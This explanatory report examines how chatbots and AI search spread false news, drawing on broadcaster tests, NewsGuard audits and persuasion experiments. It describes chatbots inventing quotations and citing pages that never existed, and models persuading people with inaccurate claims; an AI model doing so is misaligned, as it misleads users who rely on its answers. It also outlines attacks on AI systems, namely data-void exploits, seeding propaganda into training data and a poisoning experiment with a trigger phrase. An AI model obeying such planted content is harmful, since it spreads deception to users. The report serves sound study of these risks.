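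Wikipedia's ban on machine-written text excludes some accurate text, but it saves volunteers from checking every sentence of a draft that took seconds to produce. Wikipedia's editors say such text often breaks their rules, and the Wiki Education Foundation, a non-profit that supports the use of Wikipedia in teaching, has warned that its claims often do not match the sources it cites. Wikipedia can enforce its ban in ways that an advertiser or a search engine cannot, because its volunteers can delete any article and it earns nothing from page views. Since September 2026, English Wikipedia's editing software has warned people who paste in text that carries hidden data from a major chatbot. People who retype the text will not see the warning, so other editors still have to recognise machine-written text by reading it.

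## How chatbots and AI search pass false claims on

A chatbot may find a content farm's page and repeat its claims. Search engines can do the same in the AI summaries that Google, Bing and others place above their links. In 2025, about 7 percent of people in a survey of 48 countries used AI assistants for news every week, and 15 percent of those under 25 did. Those figures appear in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large test of chatbots by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU found many errors in answers that drew on good sources, so unreliable websites cause only some of the errors.

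### From a question to a cited answer

One of the test's questions was how many people had died in the earthquake that struck Myanmar on March 28, 2025. The official count rose from 144 on the first day to more than 3,000 within a week. Journalists asked four chatbots the question about two months later, when many reports online still gave counts that had been accurate when published but were now out of date. Not counting problems with sources, 47 percent of the answers had a significant fault.

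A chatbot with web access typically answers such a question in five steps, and it can go wrong at any of them:

1. Query. The software turns the question into a web search, such as "Myanmar earthquake deaths". If the search does not ask for the latest figure, early reports match it as well as later ones. The software may also skip the search and rely on what the model learned in training.
2. Pages found. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and an old page can rank highly. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, announced that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006.
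3. Passages chosen. The software picks out the extracts that best match the question. An extract with a death toll may leave out the date at the top of the article. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, noticed that chatbots often combined information from articles published at different times.
4. Summary. The model writes an answer from the extracts and may change their meaning. It could turn "1,600 dead and 3,400 injured" into 3,400 dead. Google's Gemini made a comparable mistake with a White House document, writing that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". The document presented the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.
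5. Citation. The software attaches links to the answer. In one answer about the earthquake, the AI search service Perplexity listed 19 links but referred to only three of them.

A chatbot can find the fact it needs and still write the wrong answer. Three weeks after the election of Pope Leo XIV, Copilot answered that the current pope was Francis, and added that Francis had died on April 21. ChatGPT also named Francis, but cited Wikipedia's unrelated article about Yle. It probably took the answer from its training data and added the link afterwards.

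Small error rates add up over the steps. If each of the five steps independently went right 95 percent of the time, all five would go right in only 77 percent of answers (0.95⁵). Real systems can do better, because a model that receives an old page and a new one may detect the conflict and use the new one.

Many of the links that should let readers catch these errors do not support the sentence they follow. Yle called such links "ceremonial citations". The Norwegian broadcaster NRK received convincing links to pages on its own site that had never existed, and worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted stories. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a study at Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of the unsupported claims had no citation,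 and a small share were made up.

### Apple's news summaries

Software can misstate an accurate source even when it does no searching. In late 2024, Apple introduced a feature that condensed several notifications from one iPhone app into a single line. In December, its summary of BBC News alerts included the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Mangione was alive and in custody, and the BBC had not reported otherwise. A summary of *New York Times* alerts stated that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest. In January 2025, another summary named Luke Littler as the world darts champion before he had played the final.

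The original alerts were all accurate. A headline already leaves out most of a story's detail, and when software shortens it again, "arrest warrant" can easily become "arrested". The summaries also appeared under the news organisation's name, so a reader had no obvious reason to blame Apple. After complaints from the BBC and others, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps that January.

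### The broadcasters' test

The EBU's test measured how often chatbots make such mistakes. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions drawn from real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists at each broadcaster rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the chatbot had attributed opinions to the broadcaster that it had not expressed. They rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions, and more than 3,000 including answers to questions that some broadcasters added.

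The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by inaccuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12 percent had a significant problem with it. In an answer about a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity altered one quotation and apparently invented two more.

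| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant problem would have fallen to about 34 percent, and the share with a sourcing problem to 18 percent. The test may have caused some of Gemini's failures. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reports where possible, and Gemini often credited the broadcaster but linked to another site or gave no link. The EBU suggests that Gemini did this in response to the request. Few ordinary users would make such a request, so the sourcing figure is a poor guide to everyday use. The accuracy figures are more useful, and they were similar for all four chatbots, with accuracy problems in 18 to 22 percent of answers.

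The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome. They want more control over how AI companies use their work, and two of them, CBC and Radio-Canada, are suing OpenAI. But the report prints many of the faulty answers beside the original sources, and errors such as naming the wrong pope are not matters of judgement.

The results varied greatly by question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Chatbots did worst on stories that changed quickly, had complicated timelines or required them to attribute opinions.

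The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 percent (of 362 answers) to 37 percent (of 237) about six months later. That drop is too large to be chance, and it happened even though the BBC used paid versions of three of the chatbots in the first test and free versions in the second. The share with accuracy problems fell only from 31 to 25 percent, which could be chance.

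### Tests that start from a false claim

While the EBU asked ordinary questions and looked for errors, NewsGuard starts from claims it has already shown to be false and checks whether chatbots repeat them. Each round uses ten claims from recent news, with three prompts per claim, so each chatbot gets 30 prompts. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) describes the three types: a neutral prompt asks whether the claim is true, a leading prompt assumes that it is, and a malicious prompt tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

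NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) announced that the share of answers repeating a false claim had almost doubled in a year, from 18 to 35 percent. Over the same period the chatbots stopped declining to answer, as NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) explains, because they had gained access to live web search. The published figures imply the following:

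| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots debunked more false claims in 2025 than in 2024, but they also repeated more. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer, as the AA-Omniscience test does, gives a score of 33 in 2024 and 30 in 2025, almost no change. The headline that falsehoods doubled is accurate, but it omits that nearly half of the former refusals became correct answers, assuming the other answers stayed the same.

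NewsGuard's explanation is that the chatbots now find unreliable pages and treat them as credible. The timing supports this, but the companies also replaced their models during the year, and NewsGuard did not test the same model with and without web search.

The results also vary widely between rounds because each round tests only ten claims. A single claim that fooled every chatbot on every prompt would add ten percentage points. In NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the combined rate of false answers and refusals was 40 percent in June 2025 and 25 percent in July, before the 35 percent of August. The rate of just over 28 percent for January 2026 in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) is therefore weak evidence of improvement. NewsGuard tested the same 11 chatbots on another ten claims in May 2026.

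NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard on a different test in July 2026. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions. NPR's reporters counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

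The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out that the premise was wrong. Some of the other answers were muddled. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a fake video in the magazine's name. Meta AI didn't warn until its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

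NPR also put the questions to four search engines. A search failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. That rule was probably too generous to the search engines, since a person may click on a bad link and never see a good one. A chatbot failed in this comparison if its answer did not challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots still failed less often than the search engines.

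AI summaries on search pages failed more often than the links beneath them. Google's summaries debunked the false stories most of the time, but Bing's usually did not. A search engine's AI summary and a chatbot can behave very differently, even when the same company makes both and they use the same web.

### Why the figures disagree

| Test | Questions | What counts as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
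| EBU, 2025 | Common news questions | Any significant problem | 45% |
| EBU, 2025 | Common news questions | Significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims; neutral, leading and malicious prompts | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NPR, July 2026 | False state stories; neutral and leading questions | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |

The mixture of prompts can change a result as much as the chatbot does. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim in 10 percent of its answers to neutral prompts, 30 percent to leading prompts and 65 percent to malicious ones. These are invented figures. NewsGuard's mixture would give a rate of

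(10 + 30 + 65) ÷ 3 = 35 percent

and NPR's, which has no malicious prompts, would give 20 percent. Malicious prompts are useful for finding out whether a propagandist could get a chatbot to write false stories. They are a bad guide to what happens when someone sincerely asks about the news.

Tests that define failure differently can rank chatbots in opposite orders. In the EBU's test, Perplexity had the fewest answers with a significant problem and Gemini had by far the most. Two or three months later, Euronews (2025) reported NewsGuard's results for each company. Perplexity repeated false claims in 47 percent of its answers and Gemini in 17 percent. Gemini's faults in the EBU's test were mostly missing or misleading citations, which NewsGuard did not score. Anthropic's Claude did best in NewsGuard's test, at 10 percent, but each chatbot was given only 30 prompts, so Claude repeated false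 claims in just two fewer answers than Gemini.

None of these tests measures how often ordinary users receive false news. NewsGuard and NPR choose subjects on which falsehoods are circulating, and Google objected that NPR's questions were rare. The EBU's questions are closer to everyday use, but people also ask about local events, images and videos. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that xAI's chatbot Grok mistook a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station for a missile attack on Tel Aviv. AI companies could estimate the overall rate from a random sample of real conversations, but outsiders don't have access to those conversations.

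### The dispute over the Pravda network

Chatbots that search the web are exposed to pages published to influence them. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with text meant more for language models to absorb or cite than for people to read. The best-known suspect is the pro-Russian Pravda ("truth") network, which has about 150 web addresses and mostly translates and republishes articles from other pro-Kremlin sources.

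Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, argued that the network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, was successfully grooming chatbots. In their test for NewsGuard, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about 33 percent of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48 percent of answers and were inconclusive in 18 percent. Sadeghi and Blachez also quoted John Mark Dougan, the former sheriff's deputy linked to the fake local newspapers, who told a conference in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, also warned that the network's output was probably entering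 the training data of language models.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, proposed data voids as a different explanation. A data void is a subject on which a search finds few reliable pages, so unreliable ones dominate the results. Newspapers have written a great deal about whether NATO troops are fighting in Ukraine, but almost nothing about whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, because only pro-Kremlin media have made that claim. A chatbot that searches for that claim may find only the Pravda network's version.

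To test whether grooming or data voids better explained the problem, the researchers wrote 13 questions: three about well-known false claims, five about obscure details found only in Pravda stories, and five taken from NewsGuard's test. In April 2025 they put each question to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok eight times, four in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Pravda sites should have appeared in answers to all kinds of question if grooming had worked broadly, but mainly in answers to obscure ones if data voids were responsible.

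Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 percent, cited a Pravda site, and only four of those endorsed the claim. None of the 34 were about the three well-known claims; 20 answered the obscure questions and 14 answered NewsGuard's, which Alyukov and colleagues also consider obscure. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The second criticism is hard to reconcile with the separate percentages The Decoder reported.

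Pravda citations were rare overall, but their frequency varied widely between chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited a Pravda site, Grok did so six times, and Copilot accounted for the other 28 citations. Copilot gave 80 answers to the ten obscure questions, so it cited Pravda in 35 percent of them.

Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never cited Pravda. Those falsehoods must have come from other pages or training data, or been generated without a source. Counting Pravda links is therefore a poor way to trace false answers. NewsGuard's method has a similar weakness, because the Pravda network copies its stories from elsewhere, and a chatbot that repeats one may have drawn on the original.

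The two explanations also overlap. Grooming describes what the publisher intends, while a data void describes what a search finds. Someone who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to publish on topics that few other pages cover. For this reason, Riddle, a publication about Russian affairs, argued that the two sets of findings are compatible. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) treats data voids as a means of attack. The attacker needs only the ability to publish web pages, with no special access to the chatbot or the search engine. For example, the attacker can invent a term, so that the attacker's own pages are the only search results for it.

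Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin articles whether or not other media cover the subject. That is fair evidence against careful targeting, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids without aiming at them. A better test, which neither side ran, would be to ask a chatbot the same questions with the Pravda sites in its search results and with them removed. If the false answers remained, the network would not be their cause.

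Later tests support the idea that the supply of pages matters. NPR reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack, who also studied DC Weekly, found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Demos, a British think tank, tested five language models on 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation under EU and American sanctions. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 52 percent of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way, while 16.6 percent could have served the propaganda. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without telling the user that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that it had since retired the model tested and had offered it only to software developers.

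Reliable publishers may be creating some of the gaps themselves, since many newspapers charge for access or block AI companies. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, says chatbots cite state media so often because these outlets are free to read and publish in large quantities. In the EBU's test, 58 percent of the 108 sources ChatGPT cited to Radio-Canada were Wikipedia pages, possibly because of the Canadian broadcasters' lawsuit.

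### Has the propaganda reached the training data?

A developer can block a website from a chatbot's search results in minutes, but removing the influence of text that the model has already learned from is much harder and may require retraining it. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, the digital forensics group of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, therefore searched for Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It found 37 English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 had been in a single monthly crawl of about two billion pages, they would have made up one page in 50,000.

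A small share can still matter if few other pages cover the same subject. DFRLab also cites an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The experiment did not test whether 250 articles could change a model's answers about Ukraine.

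DFRLab could not check whether models had learned the Pravda articles, because the model it tested, Llama 3.1 405B, had a training cutoff of December 2023, before the network published most of them. Instead, it gave the model the opening sentences of older propaganda articles to see whether it would continue with the original text. The model reproduced a 2023 article by the state broadcaster RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from another Russian site, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Developers filter the archive before training, so a model has not necessarily learned a page that appears there. A model that can recite an article may still reject its claims when asked about them.

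There is better evidence that state media influence language models by publishing openly and in huge volume. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* of how state control of the media affects language models, with a focus on China. According to NPR, models described the Chinese government more favourably when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English, and the study found the same pattern for other countries with little press freedom. A government that controls most of the text in a language can shape what models learn from it without a covert network.

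### Asking for banned outlets by name

In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom, asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets that the EU has banned. According to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026), three produced full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after opening web pages that stated the outlets were under sanctions. The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, identifies the three as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Gemini and Vibe, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, provided the content only after repeated requests, and Meta AI refused to provide it.

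RSF's findings concern access to banned media, so they cannot be compared with the error rates in the other tests. An accurate summary of an RT article is a true statement about what RT published, and a journalist or researcher might have good reason to ask for one. The danger is that readers may not learn from the summary what kind of outlet RT is. RSF found that the chatbots did not consistently mention the sanctions.

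Meta AI's refusal shows that a company can make its chatbot follow such a ban, but a ban on named outlets does not cover copies of their stories. The Pravda network republishes material from pro-Kremlin sources on its own websites, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors using its pages as references. A chatbot that never opens RT's website could still pick up an RT story from a Pravda page, or from a Wikipedia article that cites one. A chatbot that searched only approved sources could avoid the Pravda page, but the story could still reach it through Wikipedia if Wikipedia were an approved source.

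## What false machine-written text does to readers' beliefs

A false statement on a website changes a reader's beliefs only if they fail to recognise it as false and find it convincing. Researchers have measured separately how often people read such statements, recognise them as false and are persuaded by them. People read much less machine-written falsehood than one would expect from the number of websites that publish it, and when asked to judge short texts, they recognise most of the false ones. But conversations with chatbots can change people's opinions substantially, and people in those conversations are poor at noticing inaccurate claims.

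### How much of it people see

In August 2026, about 24 percent of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analysed 5.1 million archived pages and corrected for AI detectors' errors. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from under 5 points a year over the previous two years.

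Much of this text is neither news nor false. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six groups by how many important sites link to them. The two least-linked groups, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, accounted for 79 percent of the growth in AI text. AI text was on 27.5 percent of pages in the least-linked group and 11.6 percent in the most-linked. Links are an imperfect guide to readership, but the French audience figures also suggest that machine-written sites get little attention. People in France spent about 1 percent as much time on them as on news sites.

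AI-generated content makes up a larger share of the falsehoods that fact-checkers examine. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) puts it at nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Fact-checkers choose claims that look important, so this is not the share an ordinary reader sees. The share also depends on the medium. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found AI-generated content in 24 percent of misinformation posts on TikTok, a video platform, but only 7 percent on Facebook and 4.4 percent on X. AI text is harder to recognise than AI video, so the lower figures may miss some of it.

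Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that a larger supply of falsehoods would make little difference. Misinformation was already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. A small, active group, who tended to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, consumed most of it. They already had as much misinformation as they wanted, while everyone else mostly read a handful of mainstream outlets. People's attention is also limited, so readership does not grow in proportion to the number of false articles.

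They made a similar argument about quality. AI can help reliable publishers as well as unreliable ones, and people read far more reliable news. They concluded that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content before misinformation came out ahead. A simple calculation gives about the same range. If m is the share of misinformation in what people read, the required ratio is

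(1 − m) ÷ m

which is 19 when m is 5 percent and 99 when m is 1 percent.

This argument is persuasive for content farms. It depends on readers choosing their sources and on misinformation being a small share of what those sources provide. Simon and colleagues acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

### Whether readers can tell

Many experiments have asked participants whether an article is "real or fake", without separating whether it is false from whether a machine wrote it. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) criticises this design because a machine-written paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation.

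Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani's *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans* (2023) was an early experiment that tested the questions separately. The researchers gave 697 people, mostly from English-speaking countries, a quiz of tweets on 11 subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth. Twitter users had written some of the tweets and GPT-3 the rest. The table shows the average share of correct judgements.

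| Tweet | True or false? | Person or AI? |
|---|---|---|
| True, by a person | 72% | 67% |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 34% |
| False, by a person | 92% | 60% |
| False, by GPT-3 | 89% | 40% |

Participants believed 11 percent of GPT-3's false tweets and 8 percent of the human ones. That gap is real but small, and it is the only basis for the claim that GPT-3 misinforms better than people do. GPT-3's advantage over people was four times as large for true tweets. Overall, participants judged a tweet's accuracy better when GPT-3 had written it, perhaps because its writing was easier to understand.

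Readers could not tell whether a person or an AI had written the tweets. On average they were right half the time, no better than chance, and they guessed "person" more often than "AI".

Later models show a similar pattern. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) used text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and some smaller open models. Participants correctly judged 75 percent of the false machine-written texts as false and 66 percent of the true ones as true. They recognised 59 percent of the false texts as machine-written, but only 45 percent of the true ones. The paper suggests that a propagandist could therefore publish true machine-written text to build a site's credibility before adding fabrications, as DC Weekly's operators appear to have done.

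These scores probably overstate how well people detect falsehoods in ordinary life. Quiz participants know to look for them, and many already have an opinion about whether the Earth is flat. Few readers know when a government programme expires, so the wrong year in the *Santa Fe Reporter* would be much harder to spot.

### What one article can do

For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took six articles from real covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each original, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write three new articles on each topic. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

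In December 2021, researchers asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with each article's main claim. Each person read articles on two of six topics and answered about the other four without reading anything. The answers given without reading served as the comparison.

| What people had read on the topic | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| A GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| A GPT-3 article, leaving out two that missed the point | 45.6% |
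| A GPT-3 article from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

One short article by a now-obsolete model raised agreement by 19 percentage points. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because Goldstein and colleagues picked the best article on each topic after seeing participants' answers. Some of those articles will have done well by luck, and a propagandist would have to run a survey to find the best ones.

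Distrust of the article did little to stop it from changing readers' views. Only 39 percent found the original propaganda trustworthy, yet it raised agreement by 23 points. Most people probably had no firm opinion about Saudi Arabia and the wall, so a single article could give them one. Readers answered the survey right after reading, so it does not show how many still agreed a week later.

Newer models have not made single articles much more persuasive. DC Weekly's articles were about as persuasive after it adopted AI as before. In British experiments from 2024 and 2025, a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, which is a different measure from the percentage of people who agree.

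The broadest review is *Confronting Misinformation Produced by Generative AI* (2026), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific consortium based in Switzerland. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, it combines 60 measured effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. More recent studies reported that people found AI-generated text more accurate and credible, but had become more sceptical of AI-generated images and video. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, conclude in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (2026) that text is a more immediate danger than deepfakes.

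They also write that people now often find false machine-written text more believable than true information. This is hard to reconcile with *Interrupting the Chain*, where participants recognised three quarters of the false texts. Part of the difference may arise because rating how credible a text seems is not the same as judging whether it is true. The trend also comes from comparing experiments that used different topics, readers and questions, so better models may not be the only cause.

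The panel found that the most reliable countermeasure was to give people corrective information, such as a short explanation of how AI systems make errors, before they saw the false text. This lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, which would be about 4 to 11 points on a 100-point scale if ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points.

*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. A misleading AI-generated article influenced readers' reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a person or to AI. A warning about AI as a source lowered trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's specific claims afterwards did reduce its influence, but only the warning and correction together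 removed it entirely.

### What a conversation can do

Evans and colleagues predicted in 2021 that conversation would be more dangerous than articles, because software could adapt its statements to each listener. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested this on 76,977 British adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

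The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Giving a model personal information about the participant so that it could adapt to them added less than half a point on average. Instructing it to use facts and evidence helped more, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

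The team then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using a language model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent were accurate. But the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
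| Having open models send whichever of 12 replies a second model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models to copy persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

The instruction to use facts also made the model less accurate. With it, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. When the team combined the most persuasive choices of model, instructions and training, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points. A typical conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate, or about one false claim. With the most persuasive combination, it contained 22.1, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims.

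The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. More likely, a model that must produce many supporting facts runs out of good ones. In the Old Bailey experiments, by contrast, invented evidence was among the most effective tactics, probably because a single invented fact can decide a trial.

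*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer chatbots with people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare, but the chatbots still moved opinion 4.6 points further. The chatbots wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited them to short replies at human speed, the chatbots did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

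In these experiments, participants could hardly tell when a chatbot or a person was telling them falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims also contributed as much as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. People who can sort true tweets from false ones in a quiz may not be able to do the same when 37 checkable claims arrive within 15 minutes.

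However, the effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance.

### Arguing people out of false beliefs

A chatbot that can supply many facts quickly can be used to correct false beliefs as well as to spread them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared these uses in a study of 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that governments spray chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. A separate AI fact-check found that 91 percent of the theories were false.

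| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot was, on average, about as good at spreading a false belief as at reducing one. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. People rated the chatbot that misled them as more informative than the one that corrected them, and no more biased.

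Truth had some advantages. The chatbot changed belief by 40 points or more in 16 percent of participants when it argued against a theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one. The corrections also greatly improved the practice social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while the misleading conversations had little effect.

The third row is the most useful result for designing a truthful system. One sentence of instructions cut the misleading effect by about two thirds and left the correcting effect almost intact. The model evidently had enough information about which claims were false to avoid most of them. Even with the instruction, it raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points. The remaining false claims may not explain all of that increase, because selected true facts can also support a false theory. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue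 for the conspiracy theories.

Corrections also worked on people whom a chatbot had just misled. After a second conversation rebutted the false claims, they believed the theory less than they had before the chatbot misled them. The researchers held that second conversation immediately and told participants about the deception, and a real propagandist would do neither. Corrections may still help early in a news story, and Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) have used language models to reduce belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold.

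### Does supply matter after all?

Simon and colleagues have been right about some of this. They doubted that personalised messages would be much more persuasive, and the large British experiments found a gain of less than half a point. Their argument about attention also applies to the conversations, since participants were paid to talk about politics for nine to fourteen minutes, which few people would do voluntarily with a stranger's chatbot.

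The effect on a whole population is roughly

share of people reached × average change in each

If a campaign's chatbot reached one person in a thousand and moved each person's opinion by 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by 0.013 points, and most of that shift would disappear within a year. A weaker influence could shift average opinion more if it came from a widely used service. In 2025, about 7 percent of people in the 48-country survey used AI assistants for news every week. If those assistants shared a slant that moved each user's opinion by 2 points, the average shift would be 0.14 points, about ten times as large.

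Chatbot use weakens the argument from demand in another way. People who read conspiracy websites have usually gone looking for them, but someone who asks a chatbot how many people died in an earthquake wants the correct number and may get a wrong one. Journalists also found significant inaccuracies in 20 percent of chatbot answers in the EBU's test. If that were the share of misinformation in someone's news, the ratio of accurate news to misinformation would fall from between 20 and 100 to 4. This calculation overstates the problem, because an answer with one wrong detail can be otherwise sound.

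Simon and colleagues left chatbots' own mistakes out of their analysis because they saw no clear way for these mistakes to spread and become a serious risk to society. They also left out chatbots that form relationships with people and then mislead them, which they considered speculative in 2023. They expected publishers to control errors in AI-assisted news but warned that some might not. Two years later, few of the American newspapers that Russell and colleagues checked had a public policy on AI.

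Many chatbot errors are unlikely to move public opinion because they don't consistently favor one view. An outdated death toll, for example, misinforms one person about one event. A slant shared by many answers is more worrying. It can come from training models to give answers people approve of, or from a government controlling the text available in a language. There is therefore a strong case that fears about false articles on obscure websites are overblown, but that case is much weaker for the assistants people already consult.

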